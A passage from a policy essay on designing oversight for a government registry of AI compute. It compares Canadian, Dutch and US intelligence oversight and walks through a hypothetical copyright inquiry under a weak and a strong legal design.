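Individual approvals should expire too. The first version of Canada's Bill C-22 would have let a minister issue secret orders requiring companies to develop technical capabilities. The Intelligence Commissioner, Simon Noël, would have had to approve each order, but he warned that the minister could then extend it indefinitely without returning to him (Noël, *Additional observations from the Honourable Simon Noël K.C, Intelligence Commissioner*, 2026). In June, a House of Commons committee capped the orders at two years (SECU Committee,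 *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill with modest amendments on December 3 and sent it back to the House (Geist, *I Obviously Believe It Can*, 2026).

An agency that wants to renew a power should have to show that the power has been useful. When CSIS applied to keep one foreign dataset in 2025, Noël noted that its staff had run few searches in five years, which weakened the claim that the data would help, but he still approved the renewal. The Dutch board also considers results, and has found that intercepting internet cables produces too little relevant information for the amount of data the services collect.

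The US privacy board reviewed programs only after they had started, so agencies became freer when it lost its quorum in 2025. If each new use of the registry needs prior approval, a vacancy in the post that grants approval instead stops the agency from beginning any new use. This gives the president a reason to fill the post, though the president might still choose someone who approves everything.

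Fixed terms may offer little protection for a new oversight board. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, a registry board with power to give orders would probably be no safer from dismissal than the FTC's commissioners. Starr (2026), in *Guardrails for Democracy*, argues that the Court's broad view of executive power threatens independent agencies in general. A registry law could instead use two existing institutions that are harder for a president to control:

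- Federal judges, who have life tenure, could approve new uses and order an agency to stop. A single judge could rule, so there would be no quorum to break.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could inspect the logs. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss that person alone.

The auditors would have to take their findings to the judge. They could not give the orders themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

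Oversight also depends on funding. The Dutch overseers complained that the proposed new body would get too little money and too few staff, according to Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026). A registry law could reserve a fixed share of registration fees for inspections, so cutting the inspectors' budget would require a new law.

### A copyright inquiry under two designs

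Suppose the Justice Department suspects 40 companies of training AI models on pirated books. It asks the Commerce Department to match their names against the compute registry to see which ones had enough chips to train a large model.

In a weak design, the statute lets Commerce use the registry to protect "technology leadership". A Commerce lawyer writes a memo arguing that copyright theft by rivals harms American leadership. An employee emails the matching entries to Justice. Neither the 40 companies nor a judge knows. An inspector general might find the email years later and recommend a clearer policy, but Justice could keep the data. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies share records about individuals but does not protect companies. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

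In a strong design, copyright is not on the list of purposes, so the registry office has to refuse the request. If Justice argues that the request fits, a judge hears that argument and an advocate's reply. The judge should reject Justice's argument, because pirated books have nothing to do with diverted chips or unreported training runs. Justice can still seek a subpoena or a search warrant for the companies' own records, which would be better evidence of what they copied.

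| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A Commerce lawyer | The registry office, then a judge if Justice disputes the refusal |
| Who learns of the request | Staff at the two departments | The judge, the advocate and the inspectors |
| When the companies learn | Perhaps never | When the judge publishes the ruling, or promptly after any improper search |
| What a court can undo | Probably nothing unless someone leaks or sues | The judge can order deletion of the data and all copies |

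An employee might try to help Justice anyway by looking up the 40 companies one at a time and giving chip smuggling as the reason. If those were 40 of the year's 5,000 searches, a random sample of 300 would have about a 91% chance of including at least one. If inspectors recognized only half of the false reasons, their chance of catching the employee would be about 70%. If they read all 5,000, they would almost certainly recognize at least one false reason, and they could then use the employee's account to find the rest.

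The judge could then order Justice to delete the results, but investigators would still know which companies had the chips. The statute should therefore also bar Justice from using the results, or evidence obtained through them, against the companies. This ban would be hard to enforce if investigators claimed to have found the same lead elsewhere.

### New dangers, secrecy, speed and repeal

A closed list of purposes might prevent officials from responding to a danger nobody foresaw, such as a terrorist group buying AI chips to help design a pathogen. The law should allow a single emergency search when lives are at risk, with notice to the judge by the end of the next business day, as Walton allowed in 2009. If the judge disagreed, the agency would have to destroy the results. Only Congress could permanently add a purpose to the list.

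Agencies could abuse such an exception, but Dutch experience is fairly encouraging. In urgent cases, a Dutch service can start with a minister's spoken permission and seek the board's approval afterward. These cases fell from 5.7% of requests in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025. When the board found in 2025 that four cases had not justified the urgent procedure, it recorded the breaches but imposed no other consequence. A registry law should require agencies to delete the data they obtain in such cases.

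Some secrecy is necessary, because a smuggler who knows about a search can move the chips. That justifies delaying notice to the company involved, but not hiding how the government interprets the law. Canada's commissioner publishes all decisions with sensitive details removed. The Dutch board puts secret material in an annex that parliament's intelligence committee can read.

The existing Dutch board decides about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission, although the government defends its draft law partly by arguing that the services must act faster against threats from Russia and China. TIB (2025) reported no delays in 2024, even though its caseload had grown by more than 30%. Canada's commissioner met every legal deadline in 2024–25 with the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-2025 Departmental Results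 Report*. Appeals are slower, and the Dutch board acknowledges that its longer decisions under the temporary law delayed some operations. A registry with two purposes should produce few applications, so its judge would rarely face such a backlog.

No design can stop a later legislature from repealing the registry's limits. Congress extended Section 702 to drug trafficking by statute, and the British government deleted the rule that MI5 and GCHQ had broken. Procedural rules only make such a change more visible. Limits on what data the office collects and keeps offer more protection, because a new law can open existing files to other agencies but cannot supply entries that the office has deleted or never collected. To get customers' names, for example, the government would have to order companies to report them, giving the companies a chance to object.
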